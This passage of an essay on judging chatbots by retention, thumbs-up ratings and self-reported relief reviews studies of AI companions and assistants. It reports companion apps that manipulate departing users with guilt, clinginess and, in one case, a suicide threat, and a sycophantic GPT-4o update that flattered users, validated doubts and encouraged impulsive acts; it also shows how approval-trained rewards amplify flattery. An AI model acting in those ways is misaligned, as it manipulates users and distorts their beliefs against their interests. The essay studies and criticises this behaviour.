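Research on social media offers a closer comparison, and its results are mixed. In *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, liking for social networking sites predicted time spent on them better than wanting did, which is some evidence that time spent reflects enjoyment. But liking and wanting together explained only about 7% of the variation. People who reacted more strongly to the apps' logos checked the apps more often and scored higher on wanting, but not detectably higher on liking. *The Predictive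 Utility of Reward-Based Motives* also found that time spent and frequency of checking were associated with distinctly different motives. The correlations with logo reactions were weak, at about 0.2, and can't establish causes. Still, the findings suggest that wanting may affect how often people open an app more than how long they stay.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) tested the distinction on chatbots. Its 2,028 participants, a sample of UK adults that matched the census on age, gender and race, each talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

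The AI was Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download the numbers that determine its behaviour. This let the researchers control how relationship-seeking it was with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its replies in a chosen direction. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, confides in the user and signals that it is invested in them. The researchers made five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. In simulated tests, the steered model barely changed its manner when a user asked it to, while models that had only written instructions changed theirs readily.

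People were randomly assigned to one of the versions. They were also randomly assigned to discuss emotional and personal matters or debate UK policy, and to use an AI that did or did not remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again a month later.

The researchers paid participants by the hour, with bonuses for completing weeks, and 91% of those who started reached the end. Because of these payments, return visits in this trial are no evidence of the AI's appeal. But the payments also kept people in the trial after they had tired of the chatbot, so the researchers could track liking and wanting in those participants too.

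The main results compare the two warm versions with the two cold ones. All scales run from 0 to 100 except the last two, which use standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging the AI was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (no clear difference) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.34 |
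| Relying on the AI | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.53 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (no clear difference) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (no clear difference) |

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had come to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging, by about the same amount. A company that ran a one-day test would therefore have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm chatbot a month later.

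The researchers call the sadness in the table separation distress and use it to measure wanting. It rose over the four weeks in every group, slightly faster with the warm versions, even as people felt less understood. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, but 44% did so. When averaged, the warm and cold versions did not clearly differ in how many people said goodbye, though the moderately warm version drew the most goodbyes.

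Kirk and colleagues then estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had gone up or down. Both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more but wanted it less. The remaining 23.0% came to want it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. Warm versions made this pattern about 4 percentage points more common than cold ones did, or one extra case for every 23 people. Warm versions discussing emotional topics led to one extra case for every 11 people, compared with cold versions discussing politics.

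The 23.0% should be read cautiously because the classification used only the direction of each person's trend, so a slight drift counted as much as a steep one. The study also measured wanting by agreement with one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and agreement rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI. People can feel sad that something is ending without feeling compelled to continue it. The difference between the warm and cold versions is stronger evidence than the overall percentage, because people in both groups faced the same ending.

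Emotional health combined answers about depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The difference of 0.00 SD had a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, and even 0.05 is only a quarter of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. So the trial did more than fail to find a benefit from warmth, since it makes anything but a tiny average effect over four weeks unlikely. The lift in mood was real but brief, and it shrank as the weeks went on. (The researchers measured mood only in the emotional conversations.)

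Warmth thus increased attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship without improving users' health on average. A company that chose between the versions by asking users whether they planned to come back would pick a warm one, but it would have no grounds for expecting healthier users.

### Why talking about politics came out ahead

People who spent the month on emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (a difference of −0.06 SD, with an interval from −0.11 to −0.01). This doesn't establish that talking to an AI about one's feelings does harm, because the difference may have arisen from the policy group improving rather than the emotional group getting worse.

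Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had a single session. The emotional group was no different from them (0.01 SD), while the political group was 0.09 SD better. On those figures, the emotional conversations had no measurable effect, and something about the political ones helped. The researchers describe this as a possible opportunity cost, because time spent on feelings could have gone to something more useful.

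That explanation is less certain than the −0.06 itself. Participants were randomly assigned to discuss feelings or politics, but not to the month-long trial or the single session, and people willing to talk to an AI every weekday may differ from people who signed up for less. The interval printed for the 0.09, from 0.08 to 0.25, also fits the figure so badly that it is probably a misprint. It is also unclear why discussing politics for a month would improve mood.

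### How far the trial reaches

The participants came from the general population. A third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. Averages for such a group could hide large benefits or harms among very lonely or distressed people, the most important people to reach with an AI meant to reduce suffering. Four weeks is also short for a relationship.

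Llama-3.1-70B was far smaller than the leading models of 2025, and a more capable AI might give better advice or lead users to form stronger attachments. The warm style was realistic. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found them becoming steadily more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model matched a multiplier of 0.28, not far from the 0.5 at which attachment peaked. At the full strength of 1, people liked the AI less and grew less attached to it.

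People in the trial with warm versions of the chatbot also saw theirs as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points, and became somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend may return out of loyalty or concern for it, which has little to do with being helped.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Some companion apps appeal to that concern when people try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six of them. For each app, GPT-4o played a user 200 times, exchanging four pairs of messages with the app's character and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the replies were emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye. Across five of the apps, they judged 37.4% of replies manipulative, from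 13.5% on Chai to 59.0% on PolyBuzz. They found no manipulative replies on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, so companies can evidently build companions that let people leave without manipulating them.

In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies taken from or modelled on the apps, and participants were then free to leave. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

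| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Protests at getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer, and enjoyment didn't explain why. Curiosity explained much of the effect of replies that hinted at "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other manipulative replies. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had written back. Three-quarters of those people repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. One person whose companion had grabbed them by the arm offered to talk again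 "after 8:00 pm EST".

These were strangers in a paid study who stayed for a minute or so, which wouldn't damage anyone's life. The audit also can't establish that companies planned the replies. Several of the apps offer role-play with dramatic characters, and a model trained on fiction might produce clingy replies to a departing user without being instructed to. But the extra messages would raise an app's engagement figures whether or not the replies were planned, and most of those messages came from people trying to end the conversation.

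Users in long relationships with an AI may face stronger pressure to stay. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) reports a diary and interview study of 16 young adults with romantic AI companions. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward, sometimes with unwanted sexual advances. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. A sample of 16 can't show how common this is, but a user who stays after such a threat still raises the retention rate.

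### Whether counting returns avoids the problem

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI rejects time spent as a measure of success. It says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that "less time in the product" is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. It also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it still pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it says shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

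Return visits have an advantage over time spent. A person in the middle of a conversation may carry on because the next reply is tempting, but opening the app the next day takes a fresh decision. In the model of the impulsive and deliberate sides, the deliberate side makes that decision. Measuring return visits can also discourage some manipulation. A companion that describes grabbing its user's arm gets more messages at the time but makes people more inclined to quit, so a company that watched only monthly figures might drop the tactic. It would have no such reason to drop the "one more thing" tactic, which got the most extra messages and did not raise the intention to quit.

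People don't always come back deliberately, though. Social media research suggests that seeing a logo on a phone can prompt a return. *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more* (Cohen) reports on a study of 334 Reddit posts by people who believed they were addicted to chatbots or becoming addicted. One wrote that whenever they deleted the app, they just downloaded it again. Because these posts come from people who have a problem, they can't show how common it is among users. They do show that people may return to a chatbot even when they want to stop using it.

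The best evidence that return rates can favour the wrong model comes from OpenAI. In spring 2025 the company tested several candidates for an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which cites four employees, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning inclined to please users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

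So the company got no warning of the sycophancy from daily return, which counted in the update's favour. This is only one episode, and nobody has published figures on how HH's users fared. Some may have returned for its better coding or memory. But OpenAI judged the result bad enough to undo, and now says it is working on measures of long-term usefulness. The pressure to bring users back remains. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that in October 2025 the company aimed to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

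### When a return is good evidence

How much a return reveals depends on how often people would return if the product weren't helping them. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, makes this exact:

odds of being helped, given a return = odds before × (chance of returning if helped ÷ chance of returning if not helped)

Suppose three products each help half their users. A language app keeps 70% of those who learn something for two months, but only 10% of those who don't, so a user who is still there has an 88% chance of having learned something. A comforting chatbot keeps 60% of the people it helps and 50% of those it merely soothes, so a user's return raises the chance that it helped them from 50% to only 55%. A chatbot for health anxiety keeps 20% of those it helps, because most of them no longer need to ask, and 80% of the others. A user who is still asking after two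 months has only a 20% chance of having been helped.

If people would stop using a useless product, their coming back is therefore good evidence that it helps. They are most likely to stop when they can see for themselves whether it helps, as with a recipe or working code, and when they have a decent alternative. Coming back is poor evidence when the product relieves a feeling that soon returns. Their reason for coming back also matters. Thirty evenings of the same complaint from the employee with the bullying manager don't suggest that the chatbot did any good, but it probably did some if she rehearses asking for a transfer in March and comes back in May for help with her first week in the new team.

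A developer can estimate the ratio by following up with a sample of users some months later and checking whether those who return often are doing better than similar people who return less. The developer can also, for a random half of users, switch off notifications and messages that urge them to stay when they say goodbye. If returns fall sharply in that half, the prompts were producing most of them.

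### What falling use can mean

The widow might stop talking to her chatbot in the spring because she is sleeping again and sees more of her sister. Another widow might stop because the replies have started to sound hollow. Both would count as lost users, as would someone who can no longer afford the subscription and someone who has gone into hospital.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that people might stop using an AI for different reasons. The 18.1% whose liking and wanting both fell would probably have drifted away out of disappointment if nobody had paid them to stay. The 13.8% who liked the AI more but wanted it less, a pattern the researchers regard as healthy, might also have used it less. A company that treated both groups as retention failures might try to win back people who were content without the AI.

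People who leave after one ten-minute session probably haven't recovered. When people leave later, usage data can't show whether they recovered or were disappointed. To find out, a developer would have to contact a random sample of the people who left and ask why they stopped and how they are now.

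## Approval ratings: how liking a reply becomes a training target

An approval rating is a user's judgment of a reply or a whole conversation, usually given by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A developer can learn more from it than from a return visit, because it records an opinion. If the widow gives a thumbs-down to a numbered list of tips for coping with grief, anyone reading the conversation can probably see why.

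Developers also use ratings to train assistants, which makes any fault in them more serious. Misreading retention figures may lead a company to pick the wrong model, whereas training on misleading ratings changes what its model writes to everyone, including people who never rate anything.

### From choices to rewards

Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text. To turn it into an assistant, they commonly show people two replies to the same message, ask which is better, and repeat this many thousands of times. They then train a second model, the preference model, to predict the choices. It gives each reply a number, the reward r, and the standard formula for the chance that people will prefer reply A to reply B is

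P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The probability that a reply wins is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. A reply whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%.

Next, the assistant writes replies, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Taken too far, this produces strange text that the preference model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. A number β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. The assistant that earns the most reward after the penalty follows the rule

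new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A small β means a weak penalty, so differences in reward count for more.

### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose the employee with the bullying manager writes on Sunday night that she can't face tomorrow. One possible reply soothes her. Another sympathises and then asks whether she still wants that transfer. If raters pick the soothing reply 60% of the time, the preference model has to give it a reward higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405. If the starting model is equally likely to write either reply and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the soothing reply by exp(0.405 / 0.1), or about 58. The trained model then writes the soothing reply about 98% of the time.

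Combining the two formulas gives a shortcut. If a share p of raters prefer the soothing reply, then

new odds of soothing = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With a β of 0.1, training raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. The table gives the share of soothing replies after training, with even odds before training in every case.

| Raters who prefer soothing | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
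| 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

With a β of 1, the model soothes people exactly as often as raters would choose the soothing reply. As β gets smaller, the model comes close to always giving the reply most raters prefer, even if the majority is slight and whether or not that reply is soothing. If 55% of raters preferred the question about the transfer, she would get it 88% of the time.

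Real training is more complicated than this. A model can write far more than two replies, training usually stops short of the optimum, and companies seldom publish β. The preference model also takes the user's message as input, so it can learn that people want comfort after a death and bluntness about a business plan. But if two people send the same words and need different answers, it still gives any particular reply the same score for both.

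### The signal that OpenAI added

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had done well on daily return figures. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI explains that it trains on several rewards at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and that the relative weights of these rewards shape the model's behaviour. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

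An invented example shows how easily that can happen. Suppose the primary reward is 0.3 higher for the candid reply, the thumbs reward is 0.405 higher for the soothing one, and β is again 0.1. With both rewards fixed, the trained model gives the soothing reply 5% of the time if the thumbs reward has no weight, 17% if it makes up a fifth of the total reward, and 63% if it makes up half.

OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company thinks each change may have contributed. The episode is therefore good evidence that a company can train a model to flatter users through changes that each look beneficial alone, but it is weaker evidence about how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

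The tests before release did not stop it. Automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users while others kept the old one, and the small group seemed to like it. The only warning that didn't depend on users' approval came from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But none of the checks required for release measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. The A/B test could hardly have exposed the problem, because it counted thumbs ratings among its measures. If users click thumbs-up too readily for agreement, a model trained on their clicks will also do well in a test that counts them.

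In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In a fuller account a few days later, it committed to testing for sycophancy before each release, letting some users opt in to try models early, and treating problems of personality or honesty as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

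### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about what people approve of on a much larger scale. It studies Claude, the assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked. The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions go against their values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a chat transcript, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to disempowerment.

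The employee could run into all three kinds. If Claude had heard only her side and told her that her manager was clearly a narcissist, the conversation would have reality distortion potential. If she asked Claude whether she was a coward for staying and accepted its answer, the conversation would have value judgement distortion potential. Action distortion potential arises when someone hands over a decision or an act that expresses their values, as she would if she had Claude write her resignation letter and sent it unread.

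Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant ones, such as technical requests, and another rated the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, so the rates are approximate. Anthropic reports severe potential for distorting users' view of reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, their value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and their actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70.

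Averages over all conversations understate the problem for a system meant to reduce suffering, because about 40% of the conversations were about software. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. At these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

The definition doesn't cover every way comfort can go wrong. The man with health anxiety gets a truthful answer every night, and Anthropic classifies an accurate, properly cautious reply about symptoms as having no reality distortion potential. His problem is the repetition, which a study of single conversations can't detect unless he mentions it.

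### What people approved of, and what they regretted

Sharma and colleagues examined how users rated such conversations in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each kind of distortion, they compared the percentage of ratings that were thumbs-up with the baseline percentage across the whole sample. They did this separately for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion and for those with signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

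| Kind of distortion | Thumbs-up where there was potential | Thumbs-up where there were signs it had happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgement | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Action | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

The pattern for disempowerment potential held in every subject area examined, so it doesn't merely reflect people rating relationship advice more generously than broken code. But it doesn't show that users liked the disempowering part. Each thumbs rating in this sample covers a whole conversation, and users may have been pleased with the patience or the good prose. No one knows how they would have rated a different reply. People who leave ratings are also unusual, since they tend to do so when something went very well or very badly.

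Some users regretted acting on Claude's replies once they saw the consequences, and the lower ratings after the fact could partly reflect this. They sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners or relatives, then came back to write things like "it wasn't me". But the researchers often identified these cases by the regret itself, and people who have just expressed regret will naturally give poor ratings. Anyone who was happy with the message they sent, or who was unhappy and never came back, wouldn't appear. The figure for value judgements is even less reliable, because the December sample contained no detected case of value judgement distortion that had actually happened, which leaves only the rated conversations as evidence.

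Reality distortion is the exception, and it is the most worrying result in the study. Some users came to believe in conspiracies that Claude had endorsed, and ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. They mostly kept believing, and they kept giving thumbs-up at above the baseline rate. Someone with a false belief usually hasn't noticed the mistake, so they can't correct their rating.

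### Whether preference models pick up the taste

Human feedback is still central to training, though companies now add other material, such as examples they generate from written principles. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested whether a preference model favored the same kinds of replies that users gave a thumbs up. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, such as a user asking to be told what to do, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used best-of-N sampling, which takes N of the replies and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores.

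With the preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, the share of disempowering replies stayed close to its starting level as N grew. In the 60% example, this would be like having raters who were split nearly evenly, so training on their choices would leave the soothing reply about as common as before.

This is moderately good news, because it suggests that careful preference data can remove much of the bias in raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the jump from 60% to 98% is a risk rather than a certainty. But the preference model sometimes ranked a disempowering reply above a better one, so it would do little to prevent such replies if another part of training encouraged them. The test also used prompts chosen to provoke problematic replies, and the AI that classified the replies was sometimes inconsistent.

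### Being told you were right

Random assignment can isolate the effect of flattery in a way that observing rated chats can't. Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers decide who is to blame in a quarrel. Readers had blamed the writer in every post chosen, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

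Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict where Reddit readers had blamed the person in their position, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. The table gives the average effect of getting the sycophantic version, on scales from 1 to 7.

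| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone also varied | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied | Own conflict, live chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote differently to the other person, with 75% of those who had received criticism apologising or admitting fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

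The effect on quality ratings in the live chat looks small, but it offers a check on the invented 60%. The published 95% interval, 0.27 to 0.66, implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If so, a randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the critical one roughly 59% of the time. This conversion is rough because nobody in the experiment compared the two side by side. Still, a 60% preference seems realistic, at least when the alternative is criticism.

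Tone mattered much less than content. A warm, chatty reply and a neutral, machine-like one had similar effects on how right people felt and on whether they wanted to make amends. When Kirk and colleagues changed an AI's warmth in a trial, people became more attached to it. Cheng and colleagues changed whether an AI agreed with people, which shifted their judgement. Developers therefore shouldn't expect to remove flattery by making an assistant colder, and they can remove it while keeping the warmth.

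Users had trouble recognising flattery. Stanford University (2026) reports that the models seldom told people outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic language instead. When someone asked about having pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, one model called the behaviour unconventional and attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship. Participants in the experiments often described sycophantic replies as "objective" or "fair", and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

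### Compared with what?

The researchers measured intentions within minutes of the conversation and didn't find out whether anyone later apologised or whether the flattered participants' friendships fared worse. Being less willing to apologise also isn't always harmful. The employee, for example, doesn't owe her manager an apology, and a chatbot that persuaded her to offer one wouldn't be helping her.

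Endorsement and criticism may also each have produced part of the 1.03-point difference in the live chat, because the experiment compared an AI that told users they were right with one instructed to see their conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often took neutral replies for approval.

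In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the persuasion researcher Ben Tappin makes the broader objection that whether using a chatbot harms someone depends on what they would have done without it. For most people the alternative is probably a spouse or a friend, who may be just as quick to take their side. He cites an experiment in which 15 minutes with a chatbot reduced loneliness compared with watching YouTube, but about as much as 15 minutes with a stranger online.

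The live chat figures can illustrate his point. People's willingness to repair the conflict averaged about 4.9 with the critical AI and 4.4 with the sycophantic one. If they would otherwise have talked to a loyal friend who left them at 4.0, the sycophantic chatbot raised their willingness by 0.4 points relative to that conversation. But if the friend would have asked "what did you say to him first?" and left them at 5.2, the chatbot lowered it by 0.8. We can't tell from the experiment which is closer to the truth, because it didn't include a comparison group who talked to friends.

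Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University made a similar complaint in a letter to *Science*, quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026). Meng doubts that highly rated comments from strangers fairly represent how people treat those they know. Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that the right comparison depends on the AI's role. They chose people with no stake in the quarrel because users often treat AI as a neutral outside opinion. They leave open whether people closer to the user would differ more or less from the AI.

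Tappin is right that the study can't establish that chatbots leave the public worse off. His objection has less force against training on approval, because the person has already opened the app and the developer can only choose which reply they get. The relevant comparison is therefore with another reply from the same assistant. The experiments still lack a comparison with a reply that is sympathetic and candid without condemning anyone. People might rate such a reply almost as highly as flattery, in which case the pressure towards sycophancy would be much weaker than the experiments suggest.

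### Whose judgement a thumbs-up expresses

Defenders of ratings can argue that users should decide what they want from an assistant. If an adult wants comfort, a company that trains its assistant to give her what it considers better for her is putting its opinion above hers. Sharma and colleagues offer some of the best support for this defence. They hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements risks disempowering its user, even if it is designed to help. They also allow that the high ratings could reflect a robust wish to defer. Someone exhausted by a divorce, for example, may sensibly want help with the wording of a message.

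As with return visits, the defence works well where users can see what they are judging, such as whether a reply to bad news was tactless. OpenAI considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong, and these studies don't contradict that.

This argument works less well for ratings as a training target. When the employee clicks thumbs-up at 9 p.m., she is saying that she liked the reply, not that the assistant should stop asking her about the transfer, let alone stop asking other people. In the 60% example, four raters in ten preferred the question about the transfer, yet after training the assistant almost never asks it. A company that wanted to respect everyone's judgement would let each person choose how much challenge they want, instead of training one assistant to the majority's taste. And when people mistake flattery for a fair assessment, their approval doesn't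 mean they have made a considered choice to be flattered.

### Asking later

OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but its post doesn't define the term. A measure of it would still rely on users' judgment, but that judgment would come later. For example, people could be asked after a month whether their conversations had helped.

Training on delayed judgements would repair some of the damage by lowering the reward for replies that people come to regret. By the time people judge a reply, relief that lasts two hours has worn off, and a person who lost a friend over a message the AI wrote has had time to find out.

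Asking users to rate conversations a month later would do little about the errors they can't see, because the conversations have influenced the judgement they use to rate them. People who came to believe in conspiracies would probably still be satisfied. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded that a quarrel was entirely their sister's fault may take the sister's silence as further proof. A man with health anxiety might honestly report that the chatbot has got him through 30 bad nights.

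A monthly satisfaction survey is also hard to train on, because one answer after 30 conversations gives very little information about which replies deserve the credit. People who stopped using the product may not answer at all. Satisfaction with an assistant is different from satisfaction with one's life, though a survey can ask about both.

The employee could truthfully say at the end of the year that the chatbot had been a great comfort to her. But her rating can't reflect whether a different assistant would have helped her move to another team by spring.

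## Self-reported relief: what before-and-after ratings can show

Researchers measure relief by asking users how lonely, sad or anxious they feel, whereas a thumbs-up records what a user thinks of a reply. Researchers can also ask the same question of people who have never opened the app, to help estimate how users would have felt without it.

### Ways of asking

Researchers usually take a rating before and after a session, which measures change only over that session. For loneliness, many use a three-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, with statements such as "I feel left out".

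Experience sampling covers the hours in between. A phone prompts people at several random moments a day to record how they feel right then. If the widow talks to a chatbot at three in the morning and gets prompts at nine, one and six, a researcher can see whether the comfort lasted until lunch. People tire of the interruptions, and they may skip a prompt because they are upset, so the missing answers can differ from the recorded ones.

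In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) ended a week-long experiment with a retrospective question about how helpful the chatbot had been "for decreasing your loneliness". The wording assumes that loneliness decreased. To answer well, participants would have to remember seven sessions and guess how the week would have gone without them.

Some people describe their relief without being asked. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of 14,440 App Store reviews of Replika mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews. The Replika reviews that mentioned it averaged 4.73 stars, and the others averaged 3.96. The app may have eased the reviewers' loneliness, or lonely people may give higher ratings, as the researchers acknowledge. The reviews may also leave out people who deleted the app early because they still felt lonely.

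### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

The experiments are better evidence. In April 2023, De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways, including talking to a chatbot. Participants rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with instructions to be a talkative companion called Jessie.

| How people spent 15 minutes | Number of people | Before | After | Change |
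| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The paper concludes that the chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a person did, and better than YouTube. The chatbot clearly did better than doing nothing, by almost 12 points, but the other two comparisons are much less certain. The published averages and test statistics imply that its lead over YouTube was 3.7 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 8, so chance could account for it. The same calculation shows that a human partner could have been 7 points better than the chatbot or 6 points worse, so the experiment was too small to show that the two are equally good.

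The second row of the table has a further weakness. The researchers analysed only the 37% of that group who believed they were talking to a human, so the group was no longer random. They also excluded about half of all recruits for failing a question about the procedure, though the results held when they included these recruits.

### The same relief every day for a week

A year later the researchers gave the chatbot a newer model, GPT-4, and a memory of earlier conversations. They asked 406 people to talk to it for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only rated their loneliness once a day. Among those who finished, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. This 5.9-point drop is a small effect by convention (d = 0.20). Loneliness fell after sessions on every day of the week, and the drop was largest on the first day.

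Loneliness in the control group also fell, by about 1.4 points a day, or 8.5 points over the six days after the first. That is more than the relief from a session with the chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring. People also often report more distress the first time they answer a questionnaire than they do later, even if nothing else has changed.

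After their sessions, chatbot users were clearly less lonely than the controls, who had no chatbot, on four of the seven days. The difference was less clear on the other three. Averaged over the week, the gap was about 5 points, so the controls were about as lonely as the chatbot users reported being before each session.

The researchers later narrowed their claim. They wrote in the 2024 abstract that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness" over a week, but in the published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), that it "consistently provides momentary reductions". Stanford Social Innovation Review also quotes the published paper as claiming an effect on "momentary feelings of loneliness" over a day and a week.

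### Feeling heard

To find out what produces the relief, De Freitas and colleagues gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. After 15 minutes, people also rated how heard they felt, using statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes".

| Chatbot | Fall in loneliness | Feeling heard (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caring companion | 8.7 | 71 |
| General assistant that gave no emotional replies | 2.1 | 25 |
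| Assistant limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion | −0.5 | 12 |

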